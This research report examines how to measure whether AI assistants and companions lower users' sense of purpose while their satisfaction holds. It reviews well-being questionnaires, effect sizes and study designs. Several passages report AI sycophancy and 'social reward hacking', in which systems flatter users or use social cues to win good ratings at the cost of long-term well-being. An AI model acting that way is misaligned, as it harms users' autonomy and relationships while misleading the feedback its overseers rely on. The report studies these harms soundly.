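# Measuring whether AI companions and assistants affect users' sense of purpose as well as their satisfaction

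## Two kinds of well-being and how AI use could move them apart

Psychologists usually distinguish two kinds of well-being. Hedonic well-being is feeling good and being satisfied with life. Eudaimonic well-being is having meaning and purpose, growing, acting autonomously and competently, and having good relationships. People who score high on one tend to score high on the other, but the correlation is loose, and a technology could in principle raise the first while lowering the second. Conversational AI might do this. It includes AI companions, which are chatbots that people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, and AI assistants, which are general-purpose chatbots and agents that people use mainly to get things done.

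Suppose Dana writes funding applications for a small charity. For eight months, an AI assistant has drafted her applications and suggested her priorities for the week, and in the evenings she talks over her day with it. She gives most of its answers a thumbs-up and renews her subscription. Her mood is good because her work goes faster and her evenings are more pleasant. But over the same months, she has come to agree less and less with the statement "I have a sense of direction and purpose in life". She is no longer sure what she is good at. Her colleagues have stopped bringing her their drafts, and she follows plans she didn't make, but nobody has asked her about any of this.

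A product dashboard would not show Dana's loss. Dashboards count ratings, return visits, session lengths and cancellations, which all concern the product. Her loss is in the rest of her life, and it built up too slowly for her to blame any single answer. Ratings may even be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback from users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. That potential was judged from the text of the conversations, so the finding does not show that anyone ended up like Dana, but it does mean that a good rating is poor evidence that nobody did. This report uses "divergence" for the pattern in which satisfaction holds steady or rises while eudaimonic well-being falls.

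### What the two kinds consist of

The standard account of hedonic well-being is subjective well-being, a term that the psychologist Ed Diener did most to establish. It combines life satisfaction, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings. Ryff, Boylan and Kirsch (2021), in *Eudaimonic and Hedonic Well-Being*, point out that these measures had little theory of good functioning behind them; interest in them grew out of mid-century attempts to track quality of life. Life satisfaction is different from product satisfaction, which is how much someone likes an answer or an app. Dana could report high levels of both, but the company would learn only about the product satisfaction.

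The eudaimonic kind is the older idea. Aristotle called the highest human good *eudaimonia*, which he defined as activity of the soul in accord with virtue. He meant something closer to achieving the best within us than to enjoyment. *On happiness and human potentials* (2001), Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's review that organised the modern field around the two traditions, defines this kind of well-being as the degree to which a person is fully functioning. Martela and Sheldon (2019) describe the contrast between the two kinds as "feeling good" versus "doing well".

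Carol Ryff turned the idea into six dimensions that a survey can measure. Purpose in life means having aims and a sense of direction. Personal growth is the sense of still developing, and environmental mastery is the sense of managing one's own affairs. Autonomy means judging oneself by one's own standards and resisting pressure to think as others do. The other two dimensions are self-acceptance and warm, trusting relations with others.

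Ryan and Deci (2019), who developed self-determination theory, hold that people need autonomy, competence and relatedness to develop and thrive. Autonomy is acting from one's own volition, competence is the experience of mastering something, and relatedness is belonging and feeling connected. A single day's activity can satisfy or frustrate these needs, so a new technology may well change how fully they are met before it changes how people judge their lives as a whole.

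Martela and Steger, in *The three meanings of meaning in life*, divide meaning in life into coherence (life makes sense), purpose (it has core aims and a direction) and significance (it has value and is worth living). King and Hicks (2021), in *The Science of Meaning in Life*, describe significance as existential mattering, the belief that one's existence counts. They also show that a sense of meaning is common. Of 122 average scores from studies that used one popular questionnaire, only ten fell below the midpoint of the scale. Someone whose sense of meaning is declining will probably still score reasonably high, so a single measurement would reveal little.

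In a national survey of American adults that Ryff and colleagues describe, many respondents were high on both kinds of well-being or low on both, but others had notably higher hedonic than eudaimonic well-being, or the reverse. King and Hicks doubt that the two are so distinct, because a good mood alone is enough to raise reported meaning. The survey also compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show whether the two can move apart within one person, as Dana's case requires.

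### How purpose could fall while satisfaction holds

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue generally that meeting a user's every immediate want serves them now but sometimes leaves them worse off later, because they needed the struggle. They call one version of this "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social cues in ways that bring good ratings or longer conversations but harm long-term well-being. Their argument is based on incentives, not measurements. Experiments have tested more specific ways AI use could separate satisfaction from purpose, but they mostly cover the early steps and don't measure purpose itself.

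An assistant that does a task for someone also removes a chance to get better at it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group during mathematics practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found a similar pattern among 354 people working on fractions. When the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more problems, people who had used it did worse and were more likely to skip problems, although wrong answers carried no penalty. Unaided performance and how soon people give up should therefore change first. Felt competence may change later, since a student who keeps getting right answers has good reason to feel capable.

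Handing over decisions threatens autonomy more directly. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) asked 470 American adults to write a reflection on their past year. Half then wrote three personal goals, while the other half retyped three that GPT-5.2 had drawn from their reflection. The AI's goals were better formed, scoring 4.69 out of 5 on a standard checklist against 3.70 for the self-written goals. But people felt much less that the AI's goals were their own (4.19 against 6.22 on a seven-point scale). Among those who returned two weeks later, 46.6% of the AI group had acted on at least two goals, against 72.8% of those who wrote their own. This was an extreme test because the AI group could not edit their goals, as most real users can. Felt ownership of one's goals is the most relevant measure here. Asking about control would not be an adequate substitute, because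 in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026) people reported similar agency over decisions with and without AI, yet lower ownership in every AI condition. The link between ownership and purpose is still mostly assumed. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) takes it from earlier literature and adds an informal survey.

People who can ask a machine for help also ask each other less. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, gave 248 knowledge workers short scenarios about tasks done with or without AI, and asked whether they would then turn to a colleague. With AI, intentions to seek help were 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale, and 0.41 lower for brainstorming. They were also 0.31 points lower when AI was used privately than when it was used in a workspace that colleagues could see. Because these are intentions in imagined situations, the next step is to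 ask users how many people they asked for help that week. That count should fall before relatedness does.

Each question Dana asks the assistant is one a colleague doesn't get. That colleague may come to feel less needed, and being needed is a large part of mattering, which *Workplace Mental Health and Social Media Addictive Behaviours* describes as feeling valued by others and adding value to their lives. In *Meaning is about mattering*, Costin and Vignoles (2020) surveyed 168 students and then 442 online respondents, each group twice, a month apart. In both groups, mattering predicted later judgements of meaning, while purpose and coherence did not. King and Hicks add that mattering also predicted later purpose. If mattering does change before meaning and purpose, a survey question about mattering should detect the effect first. But a survey of AI users would miss the colleague if he doesn't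 use AI, so the question would have to go to non-users too.

This route could affect many people through their work. Jobs that were easy to automate used to be less satisfying than others, but *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that this was no longer true in 2023 data, with teachers and therapists now among those exposed. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) finds that tasks workers associate with joy and agency are disproportionately exposed to AI. Exposure only predicts where a loss could happen.

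Constant agreement from an AI is the clearest case of users rating highly something that may be bad for them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that participants rated the flattering answers as higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with an agreeable AI felt more understood and better after each session than those who used a neutral one. They also reported lower satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. In a separate test, 54.6% of participants chose the agreeable style from the three offered. The early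 measure of this effect is how much more understood people feel by those around them than by the AI. The difference was 0.56 points with the neutral AI and 0.13 with the agreeable one. It is a guess that people's sense of purpose would also suffer. People revise their aims partly because someone objects to them, which an agreeable AI rarely does, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no change in intellectual humility.

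In the first study of *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people doing creative work with AI felt less authentic and less intrinsically motivated than when they worked alone, and their mood was also worse. Both kinds of well-being were lower, so a simple question about mood would have detected the loss.

### How purpose could rise

Equally ordinary mechanisms could produce the opposite effect. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often described feeling more able to shape their own lives.

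Part of this came from the time Valerie saved. She works in budgeting in Singapore, and she used the extra hours for long lunches with colleagues instead of rushing back to her desk. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* similarly argues that AI can make work more meaningful by taking over repetitive tasks and letting people redirect their effort. The first change should be in how people spend the time they save. If Valerie's employer had filled those hours with more budgets, there would be little reason to expect any gain in purpose.

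AI also lets people attempt more things. Lotte, a German flight attendant in her mid-forties, used a chatbot to get past a gap in her skills and became a DJ. A father in Singapore learned enough about autism services to question the clinicians treating his son. Such gains can last after people stop using the tool. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026) reviews three large online experiments in which people who practised professional writing with AI put in less effort than people who practised alone, yet later wrote better without it. Reading AI-written examples worked just as well, which may explain the conflict with the fractions study, since people learn from worked examples but may not learn from supplied answers. Early measures of these gains are unaided skill and the number of new things a person tries.

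Chatbots can also help people reflect. Several of Beacock and colleagues' participants used them to put their thoughts in order, and there is experimental support for structured versions. Vannoy and colleagues describe a study that assigned 2,936 Americans to one of four well-being chatbots, on themes such as gratitude and meaning, or to a neutral one. All four raised meaning in life in the short term, along with life satisfaction and mood, and most increased people's motivation to seek human therapy. Reflection ought to affect people's clarity about their own aims first. But the researchers designed these dialogues to improve well-being, and Dana's evening chats may have little in common with them.

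AI use could also improve relationships. In another experiment in the same review, students who talked with an AI about what makes a good social interaction had more human contact the next day than students who talked with it about breathing exercises. The sense of being needed may not depend entirely on people, either. *The Benefits of Prosociality towards AI Agents* (2025) found that helping an AI agent improved mood and reduced loneliness when the task met people's need for competence or autonomy. Neither study measured mattering, which is the relevant outcome here.

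The reports of greater agency may be skewed, because Beacock and several co-authors work at Google and they recruited people who already used chatbots daily, which left out anyone who had tried one and given it up as hollow. They also warn that a felt gain may not become lasting capacity. One participant, Travis, was delighted with his improved data analysis but alarmed to catch himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum. His case suggests that the routes in both directions can operate in one person at once. If so, a single overall score would hide the opposing effects by averaging them.

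### Correlation, confounding, randomisation and effect size

*Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, 2026) reports that among 401 people who wrote gratitude reflections or letters with AI help, those who accepted more of the AI's suggestions felt less agency. This is a correlation, meaning that the two measures tended to go together. Accepting suggestions may have weakened people's sense of agency. Equally, people who already felt little agency may have accepted more suggestions, or boredom may have led people both to accept more and to feel less agency. Boredom would then be a confounder, a third factor that makes two measures move together by influencing both.

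Following people over time rules out some of these possibilities but not all. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being through reduced human interaction. But someone whose friendships are breaking up might turn to a chatbot, see fewer people and later feel worse even if the chatbot had no effect.

Randomisation deals with confounding by assigning people to groups by chance. The groups are then similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the assignment. The result applies only to the conditions the researchers compared. Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a neutral one, so the lower social satisfaction they found is an effect of agreeableness, not of AI use in general.

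Studies use different scales, so effect sizes are usually compared in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. The 0.19-point gap in social satisfaction equals 0.20 SD, which papers write as *d* = 0.20. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the agreeable-AI group would report lower satisfaction than a random person from the neutral group about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect. The gap in ownership that Chi and colleagues found was 1.38 SD, and a similar calculation gives about 83 in 100. An effect of 0.1 or 0.2 SD is too small to notice in one person but can matter across hundreds of millions of users.

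### The question

What is the effect of AI use on purpose, compared with its effect on satisfaction, for whom and over what period? Put both outcomes in SD units and write

Δ*P* = average purpose with AI use − average purpose of the same people, over the same period, without it

Δ*S* = the same difference for satisfaction

Divergence means that Δ*P* is negative while Δ*S* is zero or positive. Satisfaction with life and satisfaction with the product can differ, so each needs its own Δ*S*. A study that measures only purpose might establish harm, but it could not distinguish Dana's situation from that of someone who is miserable.

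Nobody can observe the same person over the same months both with and without AI, so every method needs a substitute for the case it can't observe. Researchers also need to specify what they are comparing the AI with, since comparisons with doing a task alone, asking a friend or using a less agreeable chatbot would give different results.

The average may hide opposite effects in different people. Chi and colleagues found that the loss of ownership was about 55% larger among people with low general confidence in their abilities than among those with high confidence. In Beacock and colleagues' interviews, the people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. Chi and colleagues followed up after two weeks, and Ibrahim and colleagues' study ended after three. Studies this short could miss a decline like Dana's, which took eight months.

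## Choosing questions about meaning, purpose and psychological needs

Researchers would see Dana's loss in her answers only if they asked about her life as well as about the assistant. Psychologists have been writing such questions for decades, so a lab rarely needs to write its own. Choosing among them takes care, because several popular questionnaires measure purpose together with good mood, and several that look ideal for AI research are about the product rather than the user's life.

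Researchers describe a questionnaire's precision with two numbers. Internal consistency, usually reported as Cronbach's alpha, rises towards 1 as people's answers to different items agree more closely; researchers commonly want at least .7. Retest stability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. A low correlation can mean either that the questionnaire is noisy or that people's lives have changed.

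### Questionnaires about meaning

The best-known instrument is the Meaning in Life Questionnaire (MLQ). Steger, Frazier and colleagues (2006), in *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, developed it because older scales contained items such as "I feel really good about my life", which measure mood as much as meaning. They wrote 83 items that avoided references to feelings, tested them on students, and kept ten. Five items measure the presence of meaning and five measure the search for it. People answer each item from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). The researcher reverses the score on the one negatively worded presence item, then adds up the five presence answers for a total between 5 and 35. Presence scores averaged about 24 in the original samples.

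Alpha for the presence score was between .81 and .86. Its retest stability was .80 over two weeks, .70 over a month, and .41 over 13 months, the last from *Stability and Specificity of Meaning in Life and Life Satisfaction* (Steger and Kashdan, 2007). Life satisfaction had a stability of .40 in the same 82 students. The .41 is a rough figure because the students answered on paper the first time and by email the second, and only 29% of those who received the email replied. Still, a user's score can evidently change considerably in a year for reasons unrelated to AI.

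The presence score measures meaning overall well but measures purpose less precisely, since only three of its five items mention purpose. The search score is harder to interpret, because people may search for meaning when life feels empty or when they already find life meaningful and are curious about more. Steger and colleagues found only a weak relation between presence and search, so a rise in searching among AI users would not by itself be a sign of harm.

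The Multidimensional Existential Meaning Scale (Login George and Crystal Park, 2017) scores purpose separately. It has 15 items, rated from 1 to 7, and the International Positive Psychology Association's guide *Meaning In Life Scientific Measures* (2024) lists its three parts as comprehension, purpose and mattering. Costin and Vignoles use a similar division in a 16-item questionnaire and add a score for overall judgements of meaning. They ask about the past month, which suits repeated surveys because every answer covers the same length of time. They also word half the items negatively, which offsets some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. In a sample of 314 social media users, Costin and Vignoles confirmed that the four scores were distinct.

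The mattering items in both questionnaires concern whether one's life matters in the grand scheme of the universe, so they may not detect some of AI's effects. Dana's colleague, whom she no longer asks for help, might still believe that his life matters in that sense while feeling that nobody at work needs him. The older General Mattering Scale fits his case better because its five questions include how much other people depend on you and how much they would miss you.

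A survey can also ask whether people suffer from a lack of meaning. The University of Innsbruck's *Sources of Meaning and Meaning in Life Questionnaire (SoMe)* has a "crisis of meaning" scale for this. The scale's stability over six months was .48, compared with an average of .72 for the questionnaire's scales. It may therefore respond sooner to changes in people's lives, but a noisier scale would also have lower stability. The full questionnaire has 151 items, far too many for a product survey.

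### Broader questionnaires

Carol Ryff's scales measure her six dimensions of eudaimonic well-being. People rate statements, about half of them negative, on a six-point scale. The original version had 20 items for each dimension, with alphas from .86 to .93 and six-week stability between .81 and .88. Hardly anyone will answer 120 items in an app, so large surveys have often used an 18-item version with three items per dimension. Its purpose score had an alpha of only .33 in a national American sample. Agreeing with one of the three purpose items, about living "one day at a time", counts as a lack of purpose, but a contented parent of small children might well agree with it. The 42-item version is a better compromise. Even the longer versions don't separate some dimensions well, because people who score high on purpose also tend to score high on growth, mastery and self-acceptance.

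The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, by Rong Su, Louis Tay and Ed Diener, has 54 items in 18 groups of three, each rated from 1 to 5. Three of the items concern control over one's life, including whether a person's life choices are really their own, which is close to what an assistant that plans someone's week might affect. The same psychologists' Brief Inventory of Thriving has ten items and one total score, with an alpha of about .9. That total is unsuitable for detecting whether purpose and satisfaction diverge, because it adds an item about purpose to items about feeling good and life going well, so a loss in one can cancel a gain in the other.

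Britain's Office for National Statistics uses a single question, which asks people to rate from 0 to 10 the extent to which they feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile". It takes a few seconds to answer, and the official surveys supply a large comparison group. But one item cannot separate purpose from mattering or enjoyment, and its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) cannot be calculated. Answers also cluster around 7 and 8, so small declines are hard to detect.

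The main instrument for autonomy, competence and relatedness is the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS). It has 24 items, rated from 1 (completely untrue) to 5 (completely true). Each need has four items about satisfaction, such as "I feel capable at what I do", and four about frustration, such as "I feel insecure about my abilities". The scale measures both because low satisfaction doesn't always mean frustration. The Center for Self-Determination Theory's *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS)* gives the example of an employee who lacks a strong bond with coworkers one day but doesn't feel excluded.

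Murphy, Watts and colleagues (2023) dispute that the scale distinguishes satisfaction from frustration. Using data from eight samples, they conclude that the apparent difference probably comes from the positive and negative wording of the items. If they are right, a finding that AI raised frustration but did not change satisfaction could be an artefact of wording. Researchers can avoid this dispute by reverse-scoring the frustration items and averaging all eight items for each need. In the scale's original four-country study, those eight-item scores had alphas from .73 to .89.

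| Instrument | Items and answers | Reliability and stability | Main weakness for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning in Life Questionnaire | 10, from 1 to 7 | Presence: alpha .81–.86; stability .70 over one month, .41 over 13 | Mixes purpose with overall meaning |
| Multidimensional Existential Meaning Scale | 15, from 1 to 7 | Alphas above .8 | Mattering is cosmic, not social |
| Costin and Vignoles's questionnaire | 16, from 1 to 7, past month | Four distinct scores in the first test | Mattering is cosmic; little used so far |
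| Ryff's scales | 18 to 120, from 1 to 6 | 120 items: alphas .86–.93; 18 items: purpose .33 | Good versions are long; dimensions overlap |
| BPNSFS | 24, from 1 to 5 | Eight-item scores: alphas .73–.89 | Frustration may reflect wording |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving | 54, from 1 to 5 | Alphas mostly above .7 | Long; only three items per topic |
| Brief Inventory of Thriving | 10, from 1 to 5 | Alpha about .9 | One total hides divergence |
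| UK "worthwhile" question | 1, from 0 to 10 | No alpha for a single item | Cannot separate purpose from its neighbours |

### Asking about the product, the task or the whole life

A person can feel autonomous while using an app but powerless during the rest of the day. Dorian Peters, Rafael Calvo and Richard Ryan account for this in METUX, a model of how technology affects psychological needs at several levels, including the interface, the task and life as a whole. Dana might find her assistant easy to steer, which satisfies her need for autonomy at the interface. She might still feel that she did little of the work when she drafts a funding application with it. We can't tell from either response whether she feels in charge of her life.

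Jörs (2025), in *Conceptualization and Implementation of Eudaimonic Well-Being in HCI*, surveyed 301 AI users with questions based on the model. Most chose to rate ChatGPT. Among those who mainly sought growth and excellence, autonomy averaged 4.39 at the interface and 4.68 in the task, but 3.10 in life. About 17% of this group scored above the midpoint for autonomy at the interface and below it in life. In another comparison, 29% reported plenty of autonomy at the interface but a loss of it in their tasks. Joers and De Luca (2025), in *Examining the Eudaimonic Experience*, reported on the same survey and found contradictory answers among people with other aims too. Asking only whether users felt in control of the chatbot would not have revealed these differences.

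Even these life-level questions require people to judge how a technology has affected them. Dana could not have answered well, because she never connected her loss with the assistant. Her answer would also depend on what she thinks of AI in general. It is better to ask about her life without mentioning AI, record her AI use separately, and rely on the study's design to test whether AI use caused any change.

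The risk of asking at the wrong level is greatest with companions. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China recruited through online communities of companion users. They reworded six items from the BPNSFS to measure whether people felt accepted, free and effective "when interacting with my AI companion". People whose needs the companion met more fully also reported more dependence on it (*r* = .53), such as irritability when they couldn't use it and choosing it over talking with people. They were also lonelier (*r* = .34).

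Lonelier people scored higher on these questions, whereas they should have scored lower if the answers had measured whether people's needs were met in life. Perhaps a companion means more to someone who has few people to talk to, in which case it may be doing them good. It may also be drawing them away from others. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities, because Liu and colleagues questioned people once and did not measure need satisfaction offline. The correlation with dependence is also partly due to wording, since one of the dependence items is that the companion "really understands me as a person", which is close to feeling accepted by it.

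Another result suggests that the adapted items had changed their meaning. When Liu and colleagues tried to separate autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three correlated at .98 or more, so they were practically the same score. Having only two items per need may have contributed, but people may also have been reporting how much they liked their companion in general, in which case the items measured satisfaction with the product.

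A simple remedy is to ask about each need twice, once about the companion and once about the rest of the user's life. A user might rate "I feel accepted by my AI companion" and "I feel close and connected with other people who are important to me". If the companion score rises over several months while the life score falls, the user is getting more from the chatbot and less from people. A high companion score with a steady or rising life score would be much less worrying.

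The Eudaimonic Interaction Inventory has the same limitation, despite its name. *Measuring the Experience of Eudaimonic Virtues in Technology Interaction* presents it as a 12-item measure of meaning, excellence, growth and authenticity while using a system. Alpha was between .85 and .90 for the whole inventory, but between .61 and .73 for the three meaning items. The weakest item was about not feeling passive, which makes sense because passive use can still support a meaningful activity, as when someone tunes a guitar with an app and then practises for an hour.

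The inventory distinguished a website designed for learning from one that served random entertaining videos, so it could be useful for comparing two versions of an assistant. But its excellence items concern concentration and involvement, so someone who loses whole evenings to a companion could score very high on them. The inventory also leaves out relationships with other people. Its developers recommend it mainly for design research and do not offer it as a measure of well-being in life.

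### Comparing people across languages

A lab with users in many countries has to know whether a question means the same thing everywhere. Researchers call this property measurement invariance. They first test whether each item is equally closely tied to the underlying need in every group. If it is, they can compare how the need relates to other measures across groups. To compare averages, they must also show that people with the same level of the need give the same answer on average, whichever language they use.

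After testing the BPNSFS on students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru, its developers dropped statements about having "a real say" and doing things "my own way" because they did not work properly in the Chinese sample. The statements may have suggested independence from other people there, more than acting willingly. Researchers who used such a statement in an AI survey might mistake a difference in translation for a difference in autonomy.

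The finished scale has done fairly well since then. *Basic psychological needs satisfaction* (Grubbs, Tóth-Király and colleagues, 2025) examined answers from 76,597 people in 32 countries and 22 languages and found partial to strong invariance. "Partial" means that some items still behaved differently in some groups, so a small gap between two countries' averages is weak evidence of a real difference. The MLQ exists in more than 20 languages, according to UConn's *Meaning in Life Questionnaire (MLQ)*, but a translation alone doesn't establish that scores are comparable. It is safest to compare users with similar people who answer in the same language, or to compare the same people's answers at different times.

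### Evidence from projects, behaviour and friends

Questionnaires measure how people see their lives, and people can be slow to notice a change. Lists of personal projects come closer to what they are pursuing. The psychologist Brian Little developed a method in which people list their current projects, from finishing a degree to seeing more of a brother, and rate each one for qualities such as importance, control and progress. A study of AI could also ask whose idea each project was. Chi and colleagues found that people felt less ownership of goals an AI had written, so it would be a specific warning sign if a growing share of people's projects were suggested by AI and felt less like their own. Researchers could return three months later and ask which projects people were still pursuing.

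The number of projects a person lists is a poor measure of purpose, because someone raising a child or writing a novel may list only one. The ratings are still self-reports, but because they refer to particular aims, Dana can say that the new fundraising plan isn't really hers without having to judge her whole life.

Behavioural tasks avoid self-report altogether. The trials with mathematics problems measured how well people did after losing access to AI and how soon they gave up. A lab could set similar tasks in writing or planning, with and without help. These would test competence and persistence, which people need to pursue an aim, but would not show whether anyone had an aim worth pursuing. People might also reasonably give up on a task because it is dull.

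Friends and relatives sometimes notice things about a person that the person does not. Steger and colleagues asked 70 students to recruit people who knew them well, and asked those people to fill in the MLQ as the student would. The friends' presence scores correlated with the students' own at .28 in the first round and .39 a month later, compared with .45 and .42 for life satisfaction. Friends therefore seem somewhat better at judging whether someone is satisfied than whether their life has meaning, which makes their reports poorly suited to detecting when the two diverge. They are more useful for reporting things they can observe, such as whether Dana still asks for their opinion. Their reports are also hard to collect. Of the 149 students who began the study, fewer than half completed both rounds and returned enough reports.

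### Scoring Dana twice

Suppose Dana answers several questionnaires in her first week with the assistant and again eight months later. With the negative item reversed, her five presence answers on the MLQ are 5, 6, 6, 5 and 6 the first time and 5, 4, 5, 4 and 4 the second, so her total falls from 28 to 22. The three items about purpose account for five of the six lost points.

| Measure | First week | Eight months later |
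|---|---|---|
| MLQ presence (5–35) | 28 | 22 |
| BPNSFS competence (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| UK "worthwhile" question (0–10) | 8 | 7 |
| UK life satisfaction question (0–10) | 7 | 8 |
| Control over the assistant (1–7) | 5 | 6 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1–7) | 6 | 6 |
| Brief Inventory of Thriving (10–50) | 36 | 36 |

Dana's results show the pattern of divergence, with her life satisfaction up, her product satisfaction steady, and her meaning and competence down. Her total score on the Brief Inventory of Thriving does not show this pattern. Her answers about feeling good, having energy, achieving her goals and life going well rise, but her answers about purpose, worthwhile activity, being able to succeed and being appreciated each fall by the same amount, so the total stays at 36.

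Dana's fall of six points is slightly more than one SD, which sounds large. Whether it is unusual depends on how much people's scores ordinarily move. If *r* is the retest stability, the typical spread of changes between two occasions is

SD × √(2 × (1 − *r*))

With an SD of 5.6 and a one-month stability of .70, the SD of the change in scores is 4.3 points. About 95% of people would therefore change by less than 8.5 points in a month without any special cause. With the 13-month stability of .41, that limit rises to about 12 points. Dana's fall is well below both limits, so nobody could conclude from her MLQ score alone that anything had happened to her.

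Averages are far more precise than individual scores. Among 1,000 users whose scores varied as much as the students' did over 13 months, chance would shift the average change by only about 0.4 points either way. A lab could therefore detect a small average decline, below 0.1 SD, that it could not establish for any one user. It would still need a comparison group to find out whether AI caused the decline.

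### A short set and a long set

The timings below come from the Eudaimonic Interaction Inventory study, in which people answered 37 items in an average of five minutes, or about eight seconds per item.

| What to measure | Short set | Long set |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and meaning | Two purpose items from Costin and Vignoles, one positive and one negative; UK "worthwhile" question | All 16 Costin and Vignoles items; UK "worthwhile" question |
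| Autonomy, competence, relatedness | One BPNSFS item for each | All 24 BPNSFS items, plus the three control items from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving |
| Being needed | How much other people depend on you | Five-item General Mattering Scale |
| Personal growth | None | Seven items from Ryff's 42-item version |
| Life satisfaction and mood | UK questions on life satisfaction and happiness yesterday | Five-item Satisfaction with Life Scale; UK questions on happiness and anxiety yesterday |
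| Product satisfaction | One question | One question |
| Current aims | None | Three personal projects, rated for importance, ownership and progress |
| Time | 10 items, about a minute and a half | 64 items and the project list, about 12 minutes |

The short set suits frequent surveys of many users. It has two purpose items because purpose is the main outcome, and they are worded in opposite directions to limit the effect of habitual agreement. It also includes questions about being needed and about competence because those feelings may change before purpose does. Individual items are less precise than the longer scales they come from, so a lab should first give both sets to a few hundred people and check that answers to the short set correlate with scores on the full scales.

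The long set suits surveys given every few months. Costin and Vignoles's questionnaire is better than the MLQ here because it separates purpose from the rest of meaning. A team that mainly wants to compare its results with earlier research could add the five MLQ presence items, which take about 40 seconds. For companion users, both sets should also include a few need items about the companion, scored separately from the items about life.

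In either set, the questions about life should come before any mention of AI, so that people don't answer them with the product in mind. Researchers should report the scores separately, because combining them into one index would repeat the problem with the Brief Inventory of Thriving.

A company also has to check the terms of use. YouthREX's *Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (2019) states that the MLQ may not be used for commercial purposes, and the Center for Self-Determination Theory requires permission for commercial use of the BPNSFS. A company can ask for permission or have a university run the survey. It shouldn't reword the items to get around the restriction, because the published reliability evidence applies only to the original wording.

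## Telling a loss of purpose from a change in mood

Scoring purpose and satisfaction separately makes sense only if they are different, and some psychologists doubt that they are. In 2008 Todd Kashdan, Robert Biswas-Diener and Laura King argued that the distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic well-being came from philosophy and did not translate well into science. They said researchers had neither an agreed definition of eudaimonia nor a consistent way to measure it. People who scored high on it also tended to be happy in the ordinary sense, so the same psychological mechanisms might produce both. If so, the gap between Dana's falling purpose and her rising life satisfaction could be little more than noise, and a lab that added purpose questions to a satisfaction survey would learn almost nothing new.

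### One kind of well-being or two

Most of the evidence comes from factor analysis, which uses the correlations between people's answers to infer a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain those correlations. The method separates the factors from random error in the answers, so two factors usually correlate more strongly than the corresponding questionnaire totals do.

Disabato, Goodman, Kashdan and colleagues (2016) found a correlation of .96 between a hedonic and a eudaimonic factor in an international sample of 7,617 people. The two factors' correlations with other measures differed by only .07 on average. *Measuring well-being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) found a correlation of .98 between subjective well-being and PERMA, a five-part model of well-being, among 517 adults. But one of PERMA's five parts is positive emotion, so some overlap was inevitable.

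In *The hierarchical framework of wellbeing (HiFWB)*, Disabato, Goodman and Kashdan (2025) conclude that one general factor, which they call *h*, sits above the narrower kinds of well-being, much as general intelligence sits above particular abilities. They report that models with several factors fit the data better in every sample they review, but they question whether the improvement always justified the added complexity. They also don't think mood and meaning are the same. The two often correlate at between .38 and .54, about as closely as the facets of conscientiousness do.

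The usual analysis assigns each scale to one factor, which inflates the correlation between two factors when a scale partly reflects both. Joshanloo (2016) instead used an exploratory model, which lets every scale draw on every factor, and the correlations fell to between .30 and .60. Later studies found the same structure in five countries. Goodman and colleagues still found a correlation of .85 with an exploratory model, so the method doesn't always make this much difference.

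Joshanloo's factors also did not match their traditional labels. Self-acceptance and environmental mastery, two of Ryff's six dimensions, grouped more with life satisfaction and mood than with the other eudaimonic scales. A lab testing whether purpose and satisfaction diverge should therefore use the purpose score rather than a total across all six dimensions, because two of those dimensions tend to move with satisfaction.

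The way people answer surveys may also raise the correlations. Replication Index's *Homo Hedonimus* (2022) explains that some people describe everything about themselves favourably, which inflates the correlation between life satisfaction and mood, although other systematic errors can reduce it. This habit presumably affects answers about purpose too.

Two replies to Kashdan and colleagues accepted the overlap but denied that it made the distinction useless. Ryan and Huta (2009), in *Wellness as healthy functioning or wellness as happiness*, said that they used measures of subjective well-being themselves but objected to restricting a young field to that one idea of wellness, because eudaimonic thinking had suggested new hypotheses and a wider range of outcomes to study. Alan Waterman's reply, also called *Reconsidering Happiness* (2008), defended the philosopher's answer that the relation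 is asymmetric. Waterman et al. explain in a study of students' activities that people who are successfully developing their potential will normally enjoy it, but they can also enjoy activities that develop nothing. Scores for enjoyment and purpose would then correlate strongly, although enjoyment without purpose would still be common.

Like the national survey of American adults, these correlations come from comparing different people, so they can't show whether AI could change one score without the other. Two scores that rise and fall together because of a shared cause can still diverge when something else affects only one of them.

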